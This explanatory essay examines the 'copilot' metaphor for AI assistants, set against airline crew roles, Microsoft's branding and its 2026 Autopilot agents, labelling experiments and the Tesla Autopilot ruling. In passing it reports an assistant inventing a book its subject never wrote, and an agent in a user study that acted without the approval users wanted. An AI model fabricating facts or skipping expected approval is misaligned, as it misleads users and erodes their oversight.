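# The aviation copilot metaphor for AI assistants and where it misleads

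## What is a copilot, and how did AI assistants come to be called copilots?

A copilot is the second qualified pilot on an aircraft, who shares the flying and the checking but is not in command. Since 2021, software companies have also used the word for AI assistants, which are general-purpose systems, built on a language model, that answer, draft or act at a user's request. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, started the trend with a programming tool. Microsoft then used the word for most of its AI products, and other companies began using it as an ordinary noun. A company can call an assistant a copilot even if it does none of a copilot's job.

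Defenders of the label like it because it leaves a human in charge of the machine. Critics, including John Naughton of the Guardian, think the human is in charge in name only. *From copilot to co-existence* (2026), a Making Science Public blog post on metaphors for AI, quotes Naughton as objecting that the word makes dependence and lost skill look natural.

### Two pilots and an autopilot

On an ordinary airline flight, the captain sits in the left seat and the copilot, whom airlines call the first officer, sits in the right. Both hold a pilot's licence and a type rating, the qualification to fly that particular type of aircraft. Before the flight, the airline names the captain as pilot in command, the one person with final authority over the flight and final responsibility for it. The captain remains pilot in command for the whole flight, even when the first officer is at the controls.

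The two pilots also divide the work in a way that has little to do with rank. If the first officer flies the outbound leg, she is the "pilot flying" and controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The captain, as the "pilot monitoring", talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists, watches the instruments and calls out any departure from the plan. They usually swap roles on the way home. A copilot therefore spends much of her working life flying the aeroplane while her superior checks her, which is not how most people picture an assistant.

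Soon after take-off the first officer switches on the autopilot, which holds or follows settings the pilots choose, such as a heading, an altitude or a programmed route. When a controller clears the flight to climb, the captain reads the new altitude back over the radio, the first officer enters it, and both check that the display matches what they heard. The autopilot then flies the aircraft to the altitude entered, even if it is the wrong one. Other equipment may sound a warning, or the controller may notice, but the autopilot has no function for asking whether the crew meant to enter that altitude, which is part of a copilot's job.

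The difference between a copilot and an autopilot is clearest when the captain falls ill. The copilot, or first officer, takes command, decides where to divert, and lands. An autopilot only handles the aircraft. Many airliners can land automatically, but only after a pilot has picked the runway and set up the approach.

### What the definition takes for granted

Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, defines a copilot as "a qualified pilot who assists or relieves the pilot but is not in command", in the wording that Making Science Public copied down in June 2026. (The dictionary's first three example sentences for this sense all came from writing about AI. None of them concerned an aeroplane.)

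The definition rests on three assumptions that are safe on an airliner but much less so in an office. One is that the user is qualified. A copilot assists a pilot, who could do the job alone and can therefore tell good help from bad. The user of an AI assistant may be a programmer with twenty years' experience, or may be asking about a field because they know nothing about it.

The definition also implies that someone has vouched for the helper. Examiners test a first officer before she carries passengers and keep testing her afterwards. For a machine, the closest equivalent in aviation is certification, in which an authority determines before use that an aircraft or its equipment meets set safety requirements.

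Saying that a copilot is "not in command" implies that somebody else is, and everyone aboard an airliner can find out who. When an office worker asks an assistant to draft a contract and sends the draft to a colleague who signs it, the worker hasn't put anyone in command.

These assumptions matter because a metaphor leads people to reason about an unfamiliar thing using what they know about a familiar one. The computer "desktop" is a harmless example. Office workers who met it in the 1980s could guess that a folder would hold documents and that they could retrieve a file from the wastebasket, but they didn't expect the documents to yellow with age. People keep some features of the original and drop others, mostly without thinking about it. This saves a lot of explanation when the features they keep are true of the new thing, and it misleads them when the features are false. "Copilot" suggests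 competence, a licence, a shared goal, a lower rank and a second person checking for mistakes, but the word doesn't indicate which of these an AI assistant has.

### From a programming tool to a brand

GitHub and OpenAI released GitHub Copilot as a technical preview on 29 June 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT. As far as Making Science Public could establish, GitHub was the first technology company to use "copilot" in its present sense. When a programmer began a line or function of code, the tool suggested how to continue it.

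GitHub presented this tool as a "pair programmer", which is a different comparison. In pair programming, two programmers share one screen. One types while the other reads along, catches mistakes and thinks ahead, and they often swap roles. This is fairly close to how the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring work together, but unlike in a cockpit, neither programmer outranks the other and nobody appoints either of them to answer for the result. Making Science Public describes the aviation image as present from the start and cites a GitHub page titled "Command your craft". That may be right, but the two comparisons differ on who decides, and GitHub used both for the same product. Neither fit especially well, because the tool proposed code and left the checking to the human, who was therefore both pilot flying and pilot monitoring.

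The idea of a computer as a copilot dates back to at least 1992, when the computer scientist Mark Weiser argued against it. In 2021, GitHub applied the idea to a product that people used every day.

Microsoft turned the word into a brand in 2023. In March it announced a Copilot for Dynamics 365, its software for managing customers and business operations. Later that month Microsoft (2023) announced Microsoft 365 Copilot under the slogan "your copilot for work". It connected large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and to the customer's own emails, calendars and files. A Windows Copilot followed, and Microsoft also renamed Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, to Copilot. Making Science Public notes that Microsoft had by then stopped calling Copilot an assistant and begun calling it a "companion". It also cites a joke by the technology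 site Ars Technica that Microsoft would soon need a Branding Copilot to keep track of roughly a dozen products with the same name.

Microsoft (2023) spoke of one copilot experience across the web, the PC and work at Ignite, its annual conference for business customers, in late 2023. It also launched Copilot Studio, which it said customers could use to build and publish their own "standalone copilots". As the lower-case plural shows, a copilot had become a type of program that any customer could make and name.

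Other companies also used the word. Merriam-Webster's examples include a Bloomberg report that the founders of Cursor, a firm known for AI programming tools, began in 2022 with the idea of an AI copilot for mechanical engineers. Similar words appeared too. Making Science Public lists co-writers, co-editors, co-designers and co-strategists, along with Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a research system that its makers present as a partner for scientists.

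The same post suggests that the prefix "co-" is popular because it implies shared work between near equals and is hard to object to, whereas "assistant" suggests a servant and "agent" suggests independence. According to Making Science Public, this vagueness is commercially valuable because a company can present the AI to investors as a partner that does real intellectual work, and to users and regulators as a subordinate that a human controls, which is what each group wants to hear. This is an interpretation of marketing language, and it does not prove that anyone at Microsoft or GitHub planned the ambiguity. But the ambiguity is real, and it would have been useful to the sellers even if nobody planned it.

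### What the makers said they meant

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the best-known account of the term in a December 2023 interview with the American public broadcaster NPR, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*. He said the company's one big design decision was to think of the technology "as a copilot, not as an autopilot". By this he meant that the human is in control and should treat whatever the system generates, such as code, text or an image, as a first draft, and he added that humans have to do their job too.

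Inskeep had asked Bing beforehand for things he did not know about Nadella. It gave him several true facts but also credited Nadella with a book of poems he never wrote. Nadella replied that Microsoft has to design the system with humans in it and teach them to correct its mistakes, and that the technology also has to improve.

So Nadella uses "copilot" partly to warn users that the assistant makes errors and that they should check its work. The warning is sensible, but "copilot" is an odd word for it. Captains and first officers check each other's work, but a captain does not treat everything the first officer does as a first draft, and a first officer who occasionally made up a radio frequency would lose the job. Only the part of Nadella's contrast about command comes from the cockpit.

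The launch post of March 2023 had made the same case to customers. Microsoft told users that they were always in control and would decide what to keep, change or throw away. It conceded that Copilot would sometimes be right and at other times "usefully wrong", and said it would prompt users to review and fact-check the output using their own subject-matter expertise. This assumes a qualified user, much as aviation assumes a qualified pilot. Yet the post also advertised Copilot as a way to quickly master what users had yet to learn, and promised that anyone could use it to go from an idea to a working app in minutes. Somebody who has yet to learn a subject has no expertise with which to check the output. Microsoft was therefore offering Copilot to passengers as well as pilots, although only the pilots could do the checking needed to make wrong output useful.

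The evidence of benefit in the launch post came from surveys of programmers who already used GitHub Copilot. Of these, 88% said they were more productive and 77% said they spent less time searching for information. These figures show that people liked the tool, but they provide little evidence about whether users caught its mistakes, as Microsoft's account of the copilot requires.

It is harder to establish who first proposed the name, and why. Inskeep writes that engineers developed the copilot concept with the limits of the technology and its users in mind, but he names no engineer and gives no date. Nadella was speaking two and a half years after GitHub's preview, and more about a design decision than about a name. A chief executive's explanation after the brand has succeeded is weaker evidence than a memo from 2021 would be. GitHub also called the same tool a pair programmer, so the name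 may well have first meant something looser, such as a helper who sits next to you, and acquired the contrast with an autopilot later.

### The fullest case for the word

The most careful defence of the metaphor also came from Microsoft, though from its researchers. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, list five things that the term implies about an AI system:

- It works under human direction and oversight.
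- It can converse fluently, so that people can work with it in natural and complex ways.
- People can give it some degree of agency, and of motivation of its own, in working towards shared goals.
- It can tackle a broad range of problems, and it has particular skills that add to the pilot's or make up for what the pilot lacks.
- It can act as a back-up, by helping to watch the situation and by taking over tasks when needed.

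Sellen and Horvitz emphasize human direction far more than anything else. In their account, the pilot makes the critical decisions, has ultimate responsibility for the flight, and can both assign duties to the copilot and take them back. The copilot has a working understanding of the current task, while the pilot understands the broader context.

This description of an airline crew is a bit too tidy. A first officer who understood only her part of the flight could not land the aircraft if the captain collapsed, and she would be a poor judge of his mistakes. Sellen and Horvitz know this, and they cite the Tenerife disaster of 1977, the deadliest accident in aviation history. Junior crew members' reluctance to challenge a KLM captain is thought to have contributed to it. A good back-up has to be able to disagree, which is hard to reconcile with Sellen and Horvitz's description elsewhere of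 the copilot as subservient.

Their argument is stronger as a specification for software. Sellen and Horvitz call "co-pilot" a useful metaphor for how AI technology "is intended to act" in relation to its user. If the metaphor describes a goal, then an assistant that ignores direction or hides what it is doing is a bad copilot that its designers need to improve, not evidence against the metaphor. A critic of the word would then have to show that the goal is wrong, or that the name leads people to believe designers have already reached it.

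They accept research showing that machines may be more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks, and that human oversight will not always lead to a better outcome. They still want a clear hierarchy with humans in command, because it makes explicit who is accountable and who must ensure that someone has weighed the best information. This seems to be the best argument for the metaphor because, unlike an argument from the machine's weaknesses, it still holds as the technology improves.

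The paper also presents the word "copilot" as useful because it leads designers to research on cockpit automation, and it draws four lessons from that research about attention, takeover, skill and trust. Most of the paper consists of such warnings, so it would be unfair to read it as advertising for the employer's brand.

The five points cover command thoroughly but leave out qualification. None of them requires that the user could do the job alone, or that anybody has examined the system before it is put into use. Further on, Sellen and Horvitz advise designers to allow for users who differ in expertise and in familiarity with the task. This is good advice, but in giving it they admit that the user, who has the pilot's role, may not have a pilot's qualifications.

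### An Autopilot inside Copilot

Nadella's contrast between copilot and autopilot did not last in branding, and by 2026 "autopilot" was a product name. The products had been moving towards agents, which are assistants that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own before a person looks at the result. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* describes a version of Microsoft 365 Copilot that moves "beyond assistance", with a feature called Cowork to which users delegate whole tasks. Sarkar, a researcher, had used "autopilot" as a criticism in a 2024 preprint, "When copilot becomes autopilot", which argued, according to Making Science Public, that people were sliding towards ceding control to AI systems.

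In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced "a new category of agents called Autopilots". These agents are always on, have their own identity in the company's systems, and act without a fresh prompt each time. Scout, the first of them, could arrange meetings across time zones, block out calendar time before a deadline and flag stalled decisions. Microsoft released it as an experiment to a limited group of customers. In August, Microsoft began to merge its consumer and business Copilot apps as a step towards a larger app. Fortune (2026) reported that the larger app would include an agent internally called Autopilot.

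Microsoft unveiled that app on 25 September 2026. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*, connects the redesign with complaints that the many Copilot products had confused customers. The new Copilot includes Home, for conversation and delegated tasks; Code, for building small applications; and Autopilot, the new name for Scout. In IT-Online's *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (2026), Jared Spataro, Microsoft's marketing chief for AI at work, says that a user gives the Autopilot a name, a role and a goal. It then follows up on email threads, runs recurring work and picks up a project again days later. In his example, a full review of a company's suppliers, the agent draws up the schedule, handles the meetings and asks the people involved for updates, and it keeps working while the user sleeps, with "no constant monitoring required".

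The name Copilot now covers what Nadella had used it to exclude, but calling this a reversal would be hasty. Nadella's 2023 remark was about drafts, and Copilot still produces drafts for people who want them. Spataro also wrote that the user sets the objective and the boundaries and remains informed and in control.

The aviation sense of "autopilot" does not fit the product either. An aircraft's autopilot keeps to its settings and does not take on tasks such as writing to suppliers. Airline pilots must also keep watching it while it is engaged, so an autopilot that needs no constant monitoring is close to the opposite of cockpit practice. An office may reasonably decide to watch an agent less, since one that chases colleagues for updates can go wrong for an hour without anyone being killed. But the reason is the lower stakes of office work, and the comparison with aircraft does not support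 that decision.

At Ignite in San Francisco on 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced Home, Autopilot, Code and a shared environment for teams called Workspaces, according to its own list. Home is now open to all customers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l'agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026), and Word, Excel and PowerPoint are generally available inside Copilot. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026) reports that Microsoft has so far opened Autopilot only to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme, beginning with some in the United States, and will publish final prices before general release.

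ITPro's *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'* describes a keynote in which Nadella called Copilot "the new operating system for work" and applications such as Word plug-ins to it. This metaphor differs from the aviation one because an operating system has users and administrators but no crew. Nadella also said in the keynote that the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood. Computertrends' *Microsoft chce z Copilota udělat „nový operační systém pro práci* (2026) reports his remedy, which is to separate what agents are able to do from the authority people give them, instead of trusting agents always to behave well.

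The controls on Autopilot follow that idea. Each agent has a named person responsible for it and its own identity, under which the system records its actions. In principle, the named person looks like a small step towards a pilot in command. Administrators can restrict or revoke an agent's access, and users can require it to ask before important steps. During setup, the agent reads the past 30 days of emails, meetings, chats and files that the user may see, but it doesn't send or change anything. Computertrends notes that Microsoft has not yet proved how well the safeguards prevent errors, unwanted actions or data leaks.

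Customers pay for Autopilot by use, in credits. Microsoft estimates that an agent that only sorts email uses 5,000 to 10,000 credits a month, while one that handles several duties all day uses more than 40,000, according to Mynavi News. Administrators can set a limit for each user. When the agent reaches that limit, it stops its automated work and no longer watches for new information. Mynavi News suggests that companies will need to arrange for people to take over when that happens.

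## Does the name change what people expect of an AI assistant?

The name probably does change what people expect, at least before they have used the assistant. A brief search found no experiment that compared "copilot" with other labels for the same AI assistant. The existing evidence concerns other labels and, in one case, cars.

People may not act on what they expect. A new user might read "copilot", expect an expert, and still check every line. The checking matters more than the expectation, because Satya Nadella's idea of a copilot depends on it. But most of the research relies on asking people what they expect or how they feel, which is much easier than measuring whether they check.

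### One travel bot under seven descriptions

The closest experiment slightly predates GitHub Copilot. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a holiday by chatting with a travel bot. The researchers had hired five customer-support workers to type the bot's replies using a fixed database of flights and hotels, so it performed as well as a human would.

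Before the chat, four groups of participants each read a different sentence, which said the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a "shrewd travel executive" or a trained professional travel assistant. A fifth group read no description. The workers did not know what a participant had read, so any consistent difference in the ratings should come from the description rather than the service.

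The researchers removed 13 people who suspected a human was involved, leaving 140. The table gives average ratings on five-point scales. The last row comes from a separate group of 80 people who read a description but never used the bot.

| | Toddler or teenager | Executive or trained professional |
|---|---|---|
| How usable people expected the bot to be | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| How usable they found it | 4.02 | 3.58 |
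| Willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to try it in the first place | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The impressive descriptions attracted people to the bot, but they liked it less after using it. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to people judging a product partly by the gap between what they expected and what they got. People are pleasantly surprised when a bot described as a toddler can book a flight, but disappointed when one described as a trained professional apologises for not having the information. A company might still sensibly choose the impressive description because it gets more people to try the product.

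However, the flattering descriptions hardly raised expectations. People who had read no description expected a usability of 2.99, compared with 3.10 for those who had read about an executive or a professional. They already assumed that a bot would be competent, and only the unflattering descriptions changed their expectations much. If the same is true of AI assistants, renaming a copilot an "assistant" would change very little, and only a name that undersold the product would make new users warier.

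A follow-up experiment had similar results. It had about 20 people per description and added a middle schooler, a young student and a recent graduate to the toddler and the professional. Willingness to keep using the bot fell from 4.42 for the toddler to 3.35 for the trained professional, but the only statistically clear differences were between some of the other descriptions and the toddler, which no company would use to market an assistant.

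Nobody has placed "copilot" on this scale. A first officer is a trained professional, so the word may belong near the trained-professional end, although the lower rank could place it slightly lower. If so, the experiment's results suggest that the name will attract users and then disappoint some of them, which would mostly be a problem for Microsoft. Their disappointment may even help safety, because people who expect a lot and get less have a reason to start checking the assistant's work.

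But users can only be disappointed by errors they notice. The travel bot performed as a competent human would, and when it lacked an answer it said so instead of inventing a hotel. Someone who knows no tax law will not notice when an AI copilot invents a tax rule, so nothing corrects the expectation that the name helped to create. Khadpe and colleagues leave both trust and tasks at which the bot fails to future work. The conversations in their study also lasted only 15 to 20 minutes, far less than a year of office use.

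The descriptions also changed opinions more than behavior. The kinds of words people used with the bot did not differ significantly between descriptions. But when the description was warm, such as the toddler or the trained professional, people wrote more (101 words on average, against 82) and chatted for about four minutes longer. A warm label may therefore get people to talk more, but the experiment did not measure whether it makes them less likely to check what the bot tells them.

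### Whom people blame

The wording around an AI system might also affect whom people blame when it goes wrong. Companies often make the product the subject of the sentence, as Microsoft's Jared Spataro did in "Copilot promises to unlock productivity for everyone". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) quotes this line as an example of language that presents an AI as someone who acts, and examines whether such language shifts blame from the company to the AI.

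Petersen and Almor gave students at the University of South Carolina a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who followed the advice were hospitalized, and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. tried to give accurate advice and made an error. In the other, a company had designed Dr. A.I. to give accurate advice, and the bad recommendation "was generated by" the system. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100. The researchers recruited 157 students and kept the 122 who finished and remembered the story correctly.

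On average, the wording made almost no difference. Students' blame ratings for the AI averaged 49.9 when the story presented it as an agent and 49.1 when it presented it as an instrument. Ratings for the company averaged 72.1 and 69.3 respectively, which is, if anything, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor had predicted. The effect appears only in statistical models that account for students' self-reported experience with AI. Students with little experience blamed the AI more when the story presented it as an agent, but students with more experience did not. If wording and experience did not interact, chance would produce a result this strong about 3% of the time.

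Petersen and Almor reply that averages are a poor guide here, because many students chose exactly 0, 50 or 100. This is fair, but the effect doesn't show in the averages and comes from one story read on one campus, so someone needs to repeat the study before anyone relies much on it. Experience made a far more obvious difference than wording. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI 59.6, while the most experienced quarter gave it 33.8.

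An earlier pair of robot studies, which Petersen and Almor cite, fits the same pattern. Factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when its description named it Paul and said it waited "patiently" while the employees ate lunch. The effect did not appear in a later study with technology students. The two studies used somewhat different methods, so the comparison is loose, but one plausible explanation is that people who already know how a machine behaves don't need a description to work out what sort of thing it is.

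If this is right, "copilot" has most influence on the people who know least about AI, who are also the least like a captain with a type rating. There is an important gap between the experiment and that conclusion, however. Both versions of the story called the system Dr. A.I., a name that suggests a qualified doctor at least as strongly as "copilot" suggests a qualified pilot. Petersen and Almor varied the grammar and kept the name, so they tested everything around the label except the label. (And what students think about blame is a separate matter from legal responsibility.)

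### What "Autopilot" meant on a car

The best-known dispute over an aviation name involves Tesla, which sold driver-assistance software as "Autopilot" and a more advanced version as "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both require an alert human driver, who remains responsible for the car.

According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, Tesla defended the name "Autopilot" by saying that it evokes the equipment on an aeroplane, which does most of the work but still needs a pilot. This is correct about aeroplanes, but most of Tesla's customers had never seen a cockpit, and in ordinary speech someone "on autopilot" is not paying attention.

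The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed formal accusations against Tesla in November 2023. A judge heard the case in July 2025 and ruled against the company. Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla's marketing, quotes the ruling as calling "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false". The judge found the name "Autopilot" ambiguous instead, and placed it in a tradition of companies using ambiguity on purpose so that they can later deny the misleading meaning. A reasonable person could wrongly believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention.

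In December 2025 the department adopted these findings but softened the penalty, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla avoided that suspension by ceasing to use the word to market its cars in California, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

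Tesla also sued to reverse the decision and regain the right to use both names. It argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they do not make the car autonomous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). It added that the department had never proved that consumers in the state were confused, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Hits Back At California DMV*, which cites CNBC. In Europe, Tesla has also begun to move away from the name "Full Self-Driving" to help win approval for the system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

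Tesla's point about proof deserves some weight. The judge considered surveys of people who had seen the marketing, but the test was what a reasonable person could believe, and a name can fail that test even if most drivers understand it. The case also didn't isolate the effect of the name. Tesla's website had claimed that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which could mislead a driver even without the word "Autopilot". So the ruling is decent evidence that an aviation word can mislead the public, but much weaker evidence of how often it does, or of how many drivers looked away from the road because of it.

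The ruling is even harder to apply to office software. A driver has one task, and a lapse of attention can kill someone within seconds. A person using a chatbot can reread the answer and usually has time to ask a colleague. But a driver can see when the car is drifting out of its lane, whereas a false sentence in a report looks exactly like a true one. A name that makes people less attentive would be less dangerous in an office, but its effects could go unnoticed for longer.

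"Copilot" is also harder to defend than "autopilot". A real autopilot needs supervision, so Tesla could defend its name by pointing to the aviation meaning, which implies less than the public thought. The seller of an AI copilot cannot do the same, because a real copilot is a licensed human who can take over and land the aeroplane. The popular meaning of "copilot", something like a helper in the next seat, describes the AI more accurately. The name should therefore mislead people less if they know little about airline crews.

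Microsoft announced its own Autopilot agents about four months after the California department confirmed that Tesla had dropped the word. The ruling was about vehicles and doesn't forbid Microsoft's use of the word. Treating the two cases as equivalent is also a little unfair, because the popular meaning that made the word misleading on a Tesla is roughly the one Microsoft intends. Whether the agents deserve the confidence the name implies depends on how well they work.

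### One name for several products

The National Advertising Division, which the US advertising industry set up in 1971 to police its own claims, has formally reviewed Microsoft's advertising for Microsoft 365 Copilot. It objected that Microsoft used one name for things that do different jobs (National Advertising Division, 2025). The aviation meaning of the name did not come up.

Copilot could create a document in Word and slides in PowerPoint. In Business Chat, a chatbot that searches a company's data and the web, Copilot could only produce text, which the user had to copy into Word or PowerPoint. Yet Microsoft called all of these Copilot and advertised them as working "seamlessly" across the customer's data. The division concluded that customers would not necessarily understand the differences, partly because of the shared name, and recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose the limits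 of Business Chat.

This was the division's own interpretation, not a measurement. When the division has no reliable evidence of how consumers perceive an advertisement, it puts itself in the consumer's place. Microsoft submitted customer feedback that showed no confusion between Business Chat and Copilot in the Office applications, but the division called that feedback limited. Customers who are confused about what a product can do also don't always report it.

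Microsoft's advertising did not mention that Copilot could summarise documents only up to about 80,000 words and rewrite them only up to about 3,000. Microsoft showed that very few users ever reached these limits, and the National Advertising Division accepted that they made no difference to how people used the product. Likewise, whatever people wrongly infer from the word "copilot" should not cause much worry if it never affects their work.

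The decision is more useful for judging surveys. Microsoft had advertised results from a study of 885 business users, in which the share who said they were more productive rose from 67% to 70% and then 75% the longer they had used Copilot. The division objected that the study measured perceived productivity, and that the answers may be biased because people know Copilot is supposed to make them productive. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis. The survey of GitHub Copilot users in Microsoft's 2023 launch post has the same weakness. If the name and the marketing raise expectations, surveys of satisfied users will partly reflect those expectations.

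The division had also asked about an implied claim that Copilot "can be used with little time spent learning". This claim relates most directly to whether the user needs to be qualified, but the decision contains no separate finding on it. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025), which made the outcome public, also focused on productivity and Business Chat. Microsoft disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing but agreed to follow the recommendations.

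Tesla and Microsoft both argued that even if their advertising was broad, accurate information was available elsewhere, in Tesla's repeated notices and on Microsoft's support pages. Under the division's rule, a disclosure cannot contradict an advertisement's main message, and a later sales conversation cannot cure a misleading advertisement. By that standard, a reminder under the chat window to check the output would not make up for a name that implied checking was unnecessary. But "copilot" doesn't clearly imply that, so it is harder to judge than "Full Self-Driving".

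### Does the word wear out?

One objection to this concern is that brand names lose their literal meaning. People who shop at Amazon don't think about a river. On this view, "Copilot" is by now just a product name, and users learn what the product does by using it.

Regular users may well take "copilot" to mean software first, and Merriam-Webster's choice of AI examples for the word is some evidence of this. A young office worker may already think of the aviation sense as the technical one.

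Studies of real use also suggest that people revise their first impressions. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports on students learning to use GitHub Copilot. After a lecture in which they learned about the tool and tried it, 60.0% of those new to it trusted it more, compared with 38.9% of those who had used it before. The students also agreed more strongly that they knew how Copilot would behave next time. Longer work on challenging tasks then helped them understand its limits. The tool had the same name throughout, so the name cannot explain these changes.

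The task also seems to matter a good deal. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five tasks, and their trust in it varied significantly from task to task. They wanted the agent to ask for approval far more on one task than on the others, but it did not ask. They were much more relaxed about suggestions they could evaluate than about actions they could not undo. This pattern would be surprising if a label permanently fixed people's trust. But "OpenClaw" doesn't describe a job, so the study can't show that the effect of a descriptive name fades.

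"Copilot" may keep its original associations longer than "Amazon" did. Microsoft has kept explaining the metaphor, which reminds people of it. Companies also use "a copilot" as a common noun for a kind of program, so the word has to mean something. The product also keeps changing while the name stays the same. Someone who learned in 2024 that Copilot writes passable emails and sometimes makes things up has learned very little about an agent that contacts suppliers overnight. That person is a new user again, and new users are the ones names seem to affect.

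An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give people the same assistant under different labels, such as "copilot", "assistant" and "drafting tool", or with no label, and plant a few errors in its output. They would count how many errors people caught in the first session and again after several weeks. The assistant should not be Microsoft's, because participants' experience of the brand would influence them. If the name's effect wears off with use, any difference between the labels should be gone by the later session. If the labels make no difference even in the first session, criticism of the word "copilot" is probably misplaced.

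Part of the method for testing a name's effect already exists. For *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), researchers built a working AI assistant for Reddit, had every participant open the same page, and varied only features of the assistant, such as whether it performed one function or three. They could vary a name just as easily, but they would need a much bigger sample than the ones so far. If 50% of people catch a planted error under one label and 40% under another, researchers would need nearly 400 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Khadpe and colleagues had about 28 per group in their main experiment.

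A study would also benefit from including some airline pilots, who know exactly what a copilot is. If the cockpit meaning influences people's expectations, the label should affect pilots differently from everyone else. If pilots and office workers respond to it in the same way, people are probably taking "copilot" to mean "helper" rather than "first officer".

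## Can an AI assistant do a copilot's job in a crew?

An AI assistant can do part of a copilot's job. It is good at sharing the work, but less dependable at noticing and objecting to mistakes by the person it works for, and it can take over from that person only in a narrow sense. On a quiet flight, one pilot and an autopilot could manage the flying, so the second pilot is there mostly to check, object and take over.

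### What the second pilot is for

Because the two pilots share the work, both have some attention to spare if an engine fails. The second pilot also checks the first. She has her own instruments and headset, so if the captain mishears an altitude, there is a good chance she heard it correctly. If she thinks he has made a mistake, she is supposed to say so, and if he collapses, she lands the aeroplane.

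Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, and one described this redundancy as "two sets of eyes and brains". Airlines require the monitoring pilot to make "callouts" at set points in a flight, such as 1,000 feet above the ground before landing. A callout is a short standard phrase that the flying pilot has to answer. At many airlines, if the flying pilot twice fails to answer, the monitoring pilot assumes that something is wrong with him and takes control.

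Crews run many checklists by "challenge and response". One pilot reads out an item, such as the flaps, and the other looks at the setting and states it, so that both pay attention to the same thing. When they hand over the aircraft, one says "I have control" and the other replies "you have control", so that they never both fly the aeroplane or both assume the other is flying it.

A few AI products have something similar. Microsoft's Scout agent flags stalled decisions, which is a sort of callout, and an agent that asks for approval before sending an email hands a decision back to the user. But a chatbot normally produces nothing until the user types something, so a user who is heading for trouble and doesn't think to ask about it gets no callout.

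### How crews learned to speak up

Airlines had cockpit crews of two or three long before they trained crew members to correct each other. In March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in fog at Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The KLM captain was one of the airline's most senior instructors. His first officer had already stopped him once by pointing out that they had no clearance from the controllers. When the captain started again, the flight engineer, the third member of the crew, asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it was. The engineer did not press the point, and the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

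In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 had a landing gear problem while approaching Portland, Oregon. The captain kept the aircraft circling for about an hour while he worked on the problem and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. The first officer and the flight engineer saw the fuel running down and mentioned it, but neither told him plainly that he had to land at once. The engines ran out of fuel and the aircraft crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

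In both accidents, somebody other than the captain had doubts or information that could have saved the aircraft. The second and third crew members could help only if they had a way to change the captain's mind. NASA brought airlines together in 1979 to discuss the problem, and United began teaching what the industry now calls crew resource management. The training teaches crews to share information, check one another and speak up to the captain. It also teaches captains to listen, because the other skills are of little use if they don't.

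The training helped but did not eliminate the problem. In 1997, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that pilots had not correctly used crew resource management in at least a third of the major-airline accidents they had partly caused. Just before a 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people, the captain gave the first officer a wrong order and the first officer did not question it. Of the three cases, this one is the closest to ordinary use of an AI assistant, whose purpose is to do what the user asks.

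### What the 1994 study counted

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 accidents at US airlines between 1978 and 1990 in which it had held the crew at least partly responsible. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration, reports that the crews made 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or question an error by someone else in the cockpit. At least one such failure occurred in 84% of the accidents, according to *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues.

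The captain was flying, and the first officer monitoring, in more than 80% of the accidents. On ordinary flights, the share is about 50%, because the pilots take turns. Crews may be safer when the junior pilot flies and the senior one checks, but the NTSB declined to draw any conclusion from this figure alone. The difference may also have a cause unrelated to first officers' deference to captains. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying than when they were monitoring.

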